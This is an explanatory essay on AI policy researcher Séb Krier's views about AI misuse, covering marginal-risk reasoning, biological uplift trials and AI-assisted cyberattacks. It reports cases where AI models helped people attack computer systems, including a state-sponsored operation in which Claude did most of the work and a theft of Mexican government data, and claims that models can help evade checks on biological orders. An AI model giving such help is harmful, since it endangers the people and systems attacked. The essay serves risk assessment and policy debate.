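# Séb Krier on AI misuse: biological and cyber uplift, marginal risk and proportionate safeguards

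## Who Krier is, and what "uplift" and "marginal risk" mean

In debates about artificial intelligence, misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Discussion of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, focuses mostly on people using them for help with making biological weapons or attacking computer systems. Developers can make both harder by training a model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it, or limiting who gets access. Each safeguard also hinders legitimate users, because a biologist working on a vaccine asks many of the questions an attacker would ask. How strict the safeguards should be therefore depends on how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with libraries, search engines and older models.

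Séb (Sébastien) Krier is a lawyer who works on AI policy at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He studied law at King's College London and public administration at University College London, according to his profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute, and practised at international firms including Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer. He left the law partly because he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* around 2016 and 2017. He became head of regulation at the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, where he led a review of AI across the public sector, and he also worked as a senior technology policy researcher at Stanford's Cyber Policy Centre. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds science, lists his present title as Frontier Policy Development Lead, while a 2026 podcast episode, Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, introduces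 him as policy lead for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do). His research at DeepMind includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. He writes essays and posts and gives interviews in a personal capacity.

He has written no treatise on misuse. The texts that bear on it are these:

- "Models on the Frontline" (February 2024), his own essay on using AI models for defence.
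- An interview on AGI governance of about an hour and a half, The Trajectory's *Sébastien Krier* (2024), published on 15 November of that year.
- "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025), a long Google DeepMind paper that includes safeguards against misuse. Krier co-signed it as a core contributor, so it carries his name but also the names of many colleagues.
- *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), his own essay on AI systems that help to build better AI systems. It has one line on cyber incidents and nothing on biological weapons.
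- The 2026 podcast, and a few posts from April 2026 on probabilities of doom, all in his own words.

Krier stated his priorities most plainly on the podcast Justified Posteriors. He said that alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, had gone better than he expected in 2017, and that he was "more concerned by other things like misuse" than by models that are misaligned from within. His reason was that a system can faithfully follow its user's intent and still do damage if that intent is nefarious. Even a controllable superintelligence, he said, "could still be used to cause enormous harm".

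That puts misuse near the centre of his view of AI risk, although he says little about it. If models become steadily more obedient, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from the people giving the instructions. A good way to measure what those people gain from the models is therefore more important for an optimist about alignment than for a pessimist.

### Uplift, marginal risk and the baseline

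Uplift is the extra ability a person gains at a harmful task from using an AI model. The natural way to measure it is to have one group attempt the task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model and another group attempt it without. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence on AI and biological harm, calls for assessments of this kind "with clear control variables" and conditions close to real life. A control variable is a factor the experimenter keeps equal across the groups, such as training or time allowed. If the group with the model also has more laboratory experience, the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

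The experiment's result depends on whose ability it measures. A virologist may learn nothing from a model that helps a beginner a great deal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, focused on beginners when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It turned on a stricter tier of protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would uplift "people with basic STEM backgrounds" who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

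Marginal risk is a different quantity. It is the risk a model adds beyond what exists without it:

*marginal risk = severity of the harm × (probability of the harm with the model − probability of the harm without it)*

Where several harms are possible, an analyst calculates this product for each and adds the results. Uplift alone does not determine marginal risk, though people often treat it as if it did. The essay *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that in Anthropic's trials of May 2025, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon by a factor of 2.53. That figure is a ratio of task scores. To estimate marginal risk from it, an analyst would also need to know how likely the rest of the attack is to work, how many people would try, and how many would die.

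The word "without" in the definition can refer to different baselines. One is a world with textbooks and search engines but no chatbots. Another is the world at the time of release, with every rival's model in it, including those that anyone can download and run. A company might also compare a new model with its own previous one, or with what competitors will probably release next month anyway. The later the baseline, the smaller the increment for the same model.

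### An invented example

Suppose an attack has three steps, and the attacker must succeed at each. All the numbers here are made up. Planning succeeds with probability 0.5, laboratory execution with probability 0.02 if the plan is sound, and delivery with probability 0.1 if the laboratory work has succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

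| Case | Planning | Laboratory | Delivery | Whole attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | none |
| Model helps with planning | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |
| Model also doubles laboratory success | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |

The middle row describes a model that looks alarming in a test of planning but adds fairly little. Even perfect planning would raise the figure for the whole attack only to 0.002, because the planning figure could at most double. Doubling the laboratory figure alone, from 0.02 to 0.04, would have the same effect, and that figure could in principle rise fiftyfold. Analysts call a step that stays hard even when the others become easy a bottleneck, and help with that step is the kind to worry about.

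The estimate also has to include severity and the number of attempts. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the model in the middle row adds 8 expected deaths per attempt and the one in the bottom row adds 26. Suppose also that five people a year would try without a model and ten would try with it, because the project now looks feasible. In the bottom case, expected successes per year then rise from 0.005 to 0.036, about sevenfold, while the chance of success per attempt rises less than fourfold. An assessment that measures only one attacker's chance of success will miss the effect of the extra attempts.

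The amount a new model adds depends on the baseline, so two different figures can both be correct. If an older, already public model had raised planning to 0.85, a new model that raises it to 0.9 would add 0.0008 compared with a world without AI, but only 0.0001, an eighth as much, compared with the older model.

Most published tests of models measure something in one column of such a table, usually knowledge or planning. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that a model that does badly on the tests probably adds little biological risk, but that doing well doesn't show whether a model adds much. This is because nobody has measured the other columns.

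Even guessed probabilities can be useful, mainly because they show which premises people disagree on. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses numerical estimates this way for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Two specialists who disagree about whether a model is "dangerous" may find that their estimates for planning are similar but their estimates for laboratory work differ tenfold. They could then design an experiment to test the laboratory estimates. The numbers also help a developer judge whether a test result is concerning.

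### Does Krier ask for this kind of analysis?

We found no statement in which Krier explicitly calls for marginal-risk analysis of biological or cyber misuse, so below we infer his method from what he has said on other subjects.

He habitually compares outcomes with what would have happened otherwise, and applies this marginal reasoning to subjects much less serious than a pandemic. Discussing AI agents that would bargain on people's behalf, he told Justified Posteriors that even people with weaker agents would probably be better off than in a world with no such agents. He judges AI summaries of research papers by whether he would otherwise have read the paper. He was more hesitant about whether machines are creative, remarking that "the right comparison is also a hard one to do".

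In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krier argues that even if machines take over 95% of a process, the small part left to humans can be a bottleneck that sets the pace of the whole. He is writing about the research that produces new models, but the same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical attack, where a nearly perfect planner still fails in the laboratory. He also notes that Indian drug makers in the 1990s got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, and that AI might likewise find ways around today's obstacles, though he expects finding them to take time.

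The essay's argument about bottlenecks applies only partly to misuse. Many of the bottlenecks it describes are courts, compliance, legacy systems and slow customers. These hold back companies much more than criminals, who don't wait for regulatory approval. Physical obstacles hold back both, so an argument from Krier's bottlenecks to low marginal risk has to rest on those.

Krier comes closest to a view on method in his posts of April 2026, which criticize "p(doom)", the single number people give for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. He prefers conditional estimates, which state what the forecaster assumes and then give a probability on that assumption. The posts are about catastrophe in general, not weapons, but the same approach applies to marginal risk, which is the probability of harm given the model minus the probability of harm without it. Someone who wants forecasts to state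 their conditions has accepted most of what this method requires. Krier would also have reason to distrust a claim that a model is safe if it leaves out its assumptions, as p(doom) does.

### The method in use: AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind made a comparison of this kind in May 2024, when it released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures and interactions of proteins and other biological molecules. The company explained its reasoning in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024). Krier is not one of the paper's eight authors, so the assessment is evidence of his employer's practice, not of his own opinion.

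The company consulted more than fifty experts over the life of the AlphaFold project, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. An internal team wrote an ethics and safety assessment, which a council within the company reviewed. The assessors used two baselines for AlphaFold 3: the AI biology tools available at the time and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that already holds structures for viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that the model "does not lead to a material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available state-of-the-art tools for predicting structures.

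Griffin and colleagues did not take this low estimate to mean that the company needed no safeguards. The free public server for AlphaFold 3 blocked a small number of viral protein sequences, as a trial of screening methods that stronger biological models might later need. The company kept the block narrow to avoid hindering useful research. When the estimate is low, it seems sensible to release the tool and use the time to practise screening.

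The weak point is the baseline. The paper gives no figure for the uplift and no definition of "material", so an outsider cannot tell how large an increment would have changed the decision. The company had also helped to create the baseline it used. Before AlphaFold, researchers relied mainly on the roughly 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. By 2024 a public database held 200 million predicted structures from the company's earlier work. This thousandfold increase did not necessarily add any danger, since knowing a protein's structure is far from having a weapon. But an assessor who used 2020 as the baseline would have found a much larger change than one who used the spring of 2024.

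### The rising baseline

That difficulty leads to the main objection to marginal-risk analysis. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so if every developer compares its new model with what is already on the market, small increases in risk can add up to a large total that nobody has assessed.

The invented attack shows how small increases in risk can add up. Suppose ten models are released in succession, each raising the chance of laboratory success by a fifth over the previous model, while planning and delivery stay the same. The chance of laboratory success rises from 0.02 to about 0.12, and the chance of the whole attack succeeding rises from 0.001 to about 0.0062. The largest single step adds about 0.001. A reviewer who counts only increases above 0.002 as material would approve all ten releases, yet the total increase is more than two and a half times that limit.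 The problem is worse if the models come from different companies, since each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the risk from the others.

The best reply is that the objection mixes up two questions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what holding it back would prevent. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, holding it back prevents very little and deprives honest users of a good tool. The increment over available models is therefore the right measure for that decision. How dangerous the world has become is a separate question, which requires comparison with a fixed baseline, such as what a person with basic scientific training could do before chatbots existed. Anthropic's test for Claude Opus 4 was closer to this second kind of measurement, because it assessed what the model would do for a certain kind of person rather than whether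 it outperformed its newest rival.

Krier's outlook suggests a further reply, though he has not made it in this form. The baseline also includes defences, and he expects society to adapt, as it did to spam. If better preparation halves the chance of delivery, it halves the risk of the whole attack, however much models help with the other steps. How reliably defences will adapt is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between viruses and software.

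The reply defends the method but doesn't justify using only the most recent baseline. It also leaves a practical gap, because a company has much more reason to measure the risk its own model adds than to track the cumulative total. Griffin and colleagues came close to admitting this when they listed assessing whole suites of biotechnologies, rather than single ones, as a future task. Assessments also go out of date quickly. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no immediate risk from the language models then available. By April 2025, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts, OpenAI judged that its models were approaching the level it calls high risk. A claim that a model adds little risk needs a date and a named baseline, and someone other than the developer should track the cumulative risk.

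## Biological uplift: does knowledge in a model become danger in the world?

We found no public statement by Krier on how much AI models help people make biological weapons. On Justified Posteriors he listed biosecurity, agents, cybersecurity and liability among the "important things to look into" in his job, but didn't elaborate on biosecurity. He has a general argument for why a capable model doesn't change the world by itself, and people who doubt the biological danger rely on a very similar one.

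*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* begins by separating how fast models improve from how fast society and the economy change as a result, which Krier thinks people confuse. Social and economic change depends on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks, which he calls "structural, not incidental". In one of his examples, someone tells an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and AI agents pay one another to build the data centres, mines and power plants the project needs. Even then, Krier writes, the system has to deal with "biological reality", as well as laws, infrastructure and people's judgements about acceptable risk.

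On the podcast he added that a lot of useful knowledge is local and uncodified, so he doesn't expect one giant model to guess everything correctly. He was explaining why businesses will still need software that fits a model to their circumstances. Biologists make the same point about laboratory skills that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into writing, which they call tacit knowledge.

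Krier's subject in both places is economic change, so applying his reasoning to weapons is our inference. Set out in premises, the argument would run:

1. Models supply knowledge.
2. A biological weapon also takes materials, hands-on skill and organisation.
3. Models help much less with those than they do with knowledge.

If these premises hold, a model's score on a test of biological knowledge overstates the danger. The argument fails without the third premise, which people often leave out. If a model could coach a beginner through the laboratory work, the need for laboratory skill would no longer protect anyone.

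### What the models know

The first premise is now hard to dispute. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22% right on average on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% and outscored 94% of the experts. OpenAI and Google have since reported that newer models score far above the expert level.

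This is more worrying than a high score on a textbook quiz, because many of the questions cover things a colleague at the next bench would know. Some so-called tacit knowledge evidently can be written down, and the models have learned it. Results from other troubleshooting tests are less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts, while the UK AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting.

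Knowledge in a model also has to reach the person using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone. Some of the models' help was therefore lost before any laboratory work began, which is the kind of loss Krier's account would predict.

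### From answers to plans

Studies in 2024 generally found that models gave no significant uplift in planning an attack. That January, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The groups using GPT-4 did slightly better than those using only the internet, but the difference could have been chance. Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND found a similar result with fewer participants. Their participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so the results partly reflected those refusals.

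Those results come from models that are now several generations old. *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites an international safety report, prepared for the Paris AI summit of early 2025, which found that performance on weapons-related questions had improved by 80% in 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic still described only mild uplift for beginners, and noted that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

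Two months later Anthropic published its trial of Claude Opus 4. Participants tried to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with the model as well. According to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks, the internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, the 2.53-fold improvement mentioned earlier. For this model, Anthropic turned on the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3.

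A plan that earns 63% of the marks may still contain an error that ruins it. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes OpenAI's "high risk" level as applying to a model that could substantially increase "the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks". A developer can't establish that from scores on documents, because it is a claim about attacks. I think Anthropic's decision was still reasonable, because waiting for evidence of attacks would mean acting too late.

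### At the bench

Testing the third premise requires putting beginners in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site did this in 2025, in a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay by a writer frightened by the virology results, describes it as the largest randomized trial of its kind. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge and a series of tasks that resembled work with viruses. They randomly assigned participants to have either access to frontier models of the time, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, or only the internet.

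About 5% of the people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the people without them, a difference well within chance. On individual tasks, the models seemed to help a little: people who had them did better at growing cells and tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that having a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

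So beginners who could have written impressive answers mostly could not do the work. This is the best evidence for the third premise, and it fits Krier's general view well.

It is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, though. The interval includes effects ranging from slightly lower success to more than double. Small gains also multiply when a project has several hard steps. If a model multiplies the chance of success at each of three steps by 1.42, the chance of completing all three rises almost threefold. At 2.62 per step, it would rise eighteenfold, if the starting chances were low enough to allow it. The completion rate in this trial showed no such increase, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with ten novices on a harmless protein-production task. They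 saw a slight advantage for the people with models, but ten people are far too few to confirm one.

In both trials, the models sometimes gave the novices wrong answers, which slowed them down, and the novices lacked the basic laboratory skills to use the right ones. Neither problem is necessarily permanent. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and a person with some training would notice more of them. The results apply to beginners using the models of mid-2025, and a lot has changed since then.

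Uplift is also harder to measure in biology than in software. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting the views of experts it convened, lists uncertain data, variation between environments and tacit knowledge among the reasons. It also describes a growing gap between what evaluators can demonstrate about models and what the models can do in practice. This is a problem for sceptics as well as alarmists, because if tests capture real performance badly, they can understate the danger as easily as they overstate it.

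There is also reason to expect the laboratory bottleneck to ease. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI may lower the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. A user whose machine does the pipetting, for example, doesn't need steady hands. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that models are already becoming more useful across the whole workflow, including troubleshooting in the laboratory and evading suppliers' checks on orders. If that is right, models are starting to help with skill and materials too, which weakens the third premise.

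Materials were never the strongest part of the argument, because much of what a biologist needs is on sale for ordinary research. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs fissile material, which is rare and which governments guard closely. The novice trials didn't measure how much protection materials or organisation provide, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and schedule. A lone attacker would have to arrange all of that in secret, so the trials may overstate how far a real beginner would get, with or without a model.

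Asked on Justified Posteriors what economists should work on, Krier complained that they sometimes sneak in an assumption that AI can't do a certain thing and build on it. "Maybe they will do XYZ," he said. "And then what?" By his reasoning, one should ask the same question about the third premise.

### The people who already have some training

Richard Moulange, AI–biosecurity policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, believes the debate has focused on the wrong people. Moulange has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and contributes to the International AI Safety Report. On the 80,000 Hours podcast with Rob Wiblin, he argued that people with some expertise gain more from AI than complete beginners do, just as an experienced programmer gets more out of a coding agent than someone who has never programmed. The gain is greatest for people in the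 middle of the range, because beginners can't act on the advice and leading specialists hardly need it.

The planning trials mostly support this. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for PhD biologists and by 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's tests, uplift rose from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave people with PhDs little uplift, and Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount. With Claude Opus 4.5, they scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as people who had only the internet, which brought the model close to a threshold Anthropic had set in advance. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic had 33 PhD-level biologists work on catastrophic scenarios. Those with models scored up to 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically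 significant difference. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

In a small trial by Kevin Esvelt (2025), however, biologists with graduate training who used models to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard did slightly worse than those who didn't, partly because the models' invented facts misled them. Despite their training, the participants may have missed these errors because they were new to the particular subject.

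Moulange doesn't dispute the first two premises and accepts that a weapon takes hands-on skill, but points out that some people already have that skill. For them, the third premise may be true and still not be reassuring, because they lack the knowledge that models are good at supplying. In the invented attack from the previous section, suppose a trained person's chance of laboratory success is 0.4 instead of 0.02. The same help with planning then adds twenty times as much to the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

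Krier's own account of research gives Moulange's view some support. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, he expects the important advances of the next few years to come from researchers working with capable agents on problems that "neither humans nor models would solve alone". He is writing about AI research, but if expertise and models combine the same way in biology, a trained biologist with bad intentions should gain more than a beginner, and a trial of beginners will miss most of the effect.

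One reply still open to someone who reasons as Krier does is that the evidence on experts consists of written work. By the middle of 2026 there seems to have been no published trial of trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without a model, so nobody knows how much of their advantage on paper carries over to the lab. This is a fair point, but I wouldn't rely on it for long, because the novices failed partly for lack of basic skills and the ability to recognise bad advice, and trained people have more of both.

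A more durable reply is that there are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and most of them have employers, colleagues and careers to lose. Krier told Justified Posteriors that he expects some people to instruct AI systems to do bad things, and that society will need rules, laws and norms that discourage such behaviour, punish it or make it "not worthwhile". Those work best on people with something to lose. None of the trials shows whether the small number of potential attackers among trained biologists outweighs their greater ability, because the trials measure what people can do and not how many would want to do harm.

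Moulange also worries about governments, and the reply about incentives doesn't apply to them. The US State Department assesses that Russia, Iran and North Korea pursue biological weapons. A state programme already has materials, trained staff and organisation, so the second premise hardly applies to it. Moulange fears that AI could help such a programme build something worse than anything found in nature. Krier might doubt this, because he thinks today's systems are better at exploiting existing ideas than at producing new ones. But a state's scientists can supply some of the new ideas, and known diseases are dangerous enough even without new ideas.

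Krier and Moulange may agree more on what to do than on how worried to be. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange calls building better defences with AI perhaps the most important strategy against extreme AI risks, which is close to Krier's hope that society will adapt. But Moulange complains that people have adopted the slogan without working out what it requires. Google DeepMind has its own bioresilience programme, but adaptation in biology depends on people building such defences before an attack. Krier's comparison with spam gives little guidance on that, because spam was a nuisance that people could learn from as it arrived, while a first engineered epidemic may do far more harm before society learns from it.

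## Cyber uplift: more incidents first, adaptation later

Krier's comparison with spam comes from a remark about hacking, which it fits better than it fits epidemics. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* he writes that AI will bring all sorts of harms, and that people will deal with many of them once they become bad enough. For example, he expects "more cyber incidents in the short run but better adaptation over time", as happened with spam and denial-of-service attacks. This is his clearest statement on AI and hacking, but it is a single clause with no dates or numbers, so readers must infer the argument behind it.

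### The two precedents

Defenders made most spam and denial-of-service attacks ineffective without getting rid of the attackers. In the early 2000s, spam threatened to make email unusable because sending a million messages cost almost nothing. Email providers responded with filters that learned from users' complaints, lists of known bad senders, and checks on whether a message really came from the address it showed. Spammers still send enormous amounts, but most people see little of it. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't get through, also kept growing, but large network companies learned to absorb the traffic for their customers.

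AI-assisted hacking resembles both, because each automated attempt takes so few resources that attackers can accept a low success rate. Automated attacks also tend to look alike, which helps defenders recognise them.

Fixing software flaws is very different from filtering spam, though. A handful of email providers could protect a billion people by improving their own filters, but removing a software flaw requires the program's maintainers to write a patch and every organisation that uses the program to install it. A missed attack also does more harm. A spam filter that lets through one bad message in a hundred is still decent, but an intruder may need to get in only once. Stolen medical records also can't be made private again, whereas a website recovers when a flood of traffic stops.

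Krier's forecast will come true only if defenders get tools about as good as the attackers' at about the same time, firms have strong reasons to fix whatever threatens their customers, and the damage stays recoverable while they do it. Krier states only something close to the second condition, writing that companies have an interest in their AI agents not being "vulnerable to serious attacks that threaten their consumer base". Extending that point from AI agents to all software is an inference, as are the other two conditions.

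### Mythos and who got it first

The premise about equal tools had its first big test on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

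Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first instead of releasing it to the public. It offered access and up to $100 million in usage credits to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In October Anthropic moved its partners into a wider programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply. Krier appears to have made no public comment on Mythos, although his employer's parent company was a launch partner.

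The organisations on the list were better off than if they and attackers had equal tools, because they had the model before attackers had anything like it. But the list covered only about 200 organisations, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure gets defended first.

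Having the same AI tools as attackers also doesn't mean defenders can use them as much. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if a careless AI agent breaks something, while a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems may shut itself down.

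Even if AI speeds up both sides, defenders can be worse off for a while. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company takes 40 days to install the patch, so it is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 20, the company is exposed for 19 days despite patching twice as fast. If it later gets its patching time down to 2 days, it is exposed for only 1 day. A second company that still takes 40 days is exposed for 39. These numbers are invented, but the first company follows the pattern Krier predicts for organisations that adapt, in which risk rises and then falls, while the second company's risk stays higher.

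### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

Some firms do fix flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an earlier Claude model. Business customers using a weaker, publicly available model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source software usually depends on volunteers.

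The volunteers are having a much harder time. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
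| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog nearly tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in just over five months. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, and the models have produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits how many it can report, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Krier's essay describes this kind of human bottleneck.

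Writing patches faster won't help with every flaw. Chainguard, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, says in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that many of the flaws models find affect only old versions of a program. The maintainers fixed the current version, sometimes years ago, and have good reasons not to patch the old ones, but organisations still run them.

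The premise about firms holds best where one company owns the code, employs the engineers and would lose customers after a breach. It is much weaker where a volunteer writes software that thousands of organisations use for free.

### The attacks arrive

For most of 2026, patches were more visible than attacks. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

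Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The same week, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, with no major disruption (The Hacker News, 2026, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*).

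Krier's prediction of more incidents therefore looks right so far, though total attacks may have risen by less than AI-assisted attacks, because some of these attackers would have broken in without AI. An estimate of marginal risk would have to subtract those cases, and the agencies' figures don't allow that.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so most of the uplift was in the number of attempts.

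Holding back Mythos could not have prevented much of this, because the NCSC attributes the low cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Such software is hard to withdraw. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control consoles for one such tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody knows how many attacks these consoles represent.

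The models are also still improving, so organisations are adapting to a threat that changes every few months. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, and by 1 December two models had solved the hardest hacking test the institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The damage from cyberattacks has mostly been recoverable so far. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year, and the world economy evidently keeps going despite it. But that figure doesn't show how bad the worst cases could be. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a long power or water outage kills people, later improvements in security won't undo the harm, and spam and denial-of-service attacks offer little precedent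 for that.

### Detection, deception and slow organisations

Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives a reason to expect defenders' adaptation to outweigh attackers' gains. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that attackers depend on deception, because they have to get in unnoticed and make a system misbehave, while defenders depend on detecting them. AI models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data and much worse at being original or cunning. They therefore let attackers launch more attacks for the same effort, but do little to improve the chance of reaching a particular target and staying hidden there. Maschmeyer expects the defender's advantage to grow with the stakes, because large organisations have more data for their models to work on and the attacks on them require more cunning.

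He supports this with attacks that made headlines. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in an operation against about 30 targets, but failed against most of them. Activists who used Claude and ChatGPT stole 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, another group had taken more than 15 times as much without AI.

Maschmeyer published this the day after Anthropic announced Mythos. He thought humans were still better at finding the most prized flaws, and that models became less useful as the work moved from finding flaws to exploiting them, but Mythos was very good at both finding and exploiting them. His point about deception has held up better. The NCSC describes the attacks of autumn 2026 as noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that future tools may be stealthier.

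The opposing argument is that many organisations can't use the defender's advantage. A small firm with old software and no security staff may have nobody to read a model's alerts, even if they are accurate. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says the threat is growing because attackers can now find at scale the weaknesses that organisations tolerated for years. The Swiss victims included small and medium-sized companies.

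Krier's essay supports this argument. Installing patches and buying AI defences are forms of adoption, so they face the bottlenecks he describes, and he writes that "institutional adaptation is itself often contested and uneven". Anyone persuaded by his case against a sudden economic takeoff should expect many organisations to be slow to strengthen their defences too.

Maschmeyer concedes much of this. He writes that organisations with few resources will "bear the brunt of AI-empowered attacks", and that defenders have the advantage only if people patch the flaws. He and the NCSC are partly discussing different targets, since he writes mainly about conflict between states and the agency has to consider every organisation, including dental practices and town councils. How many organisations will stay slow, and whether someone else can protect them, remain in dispute.

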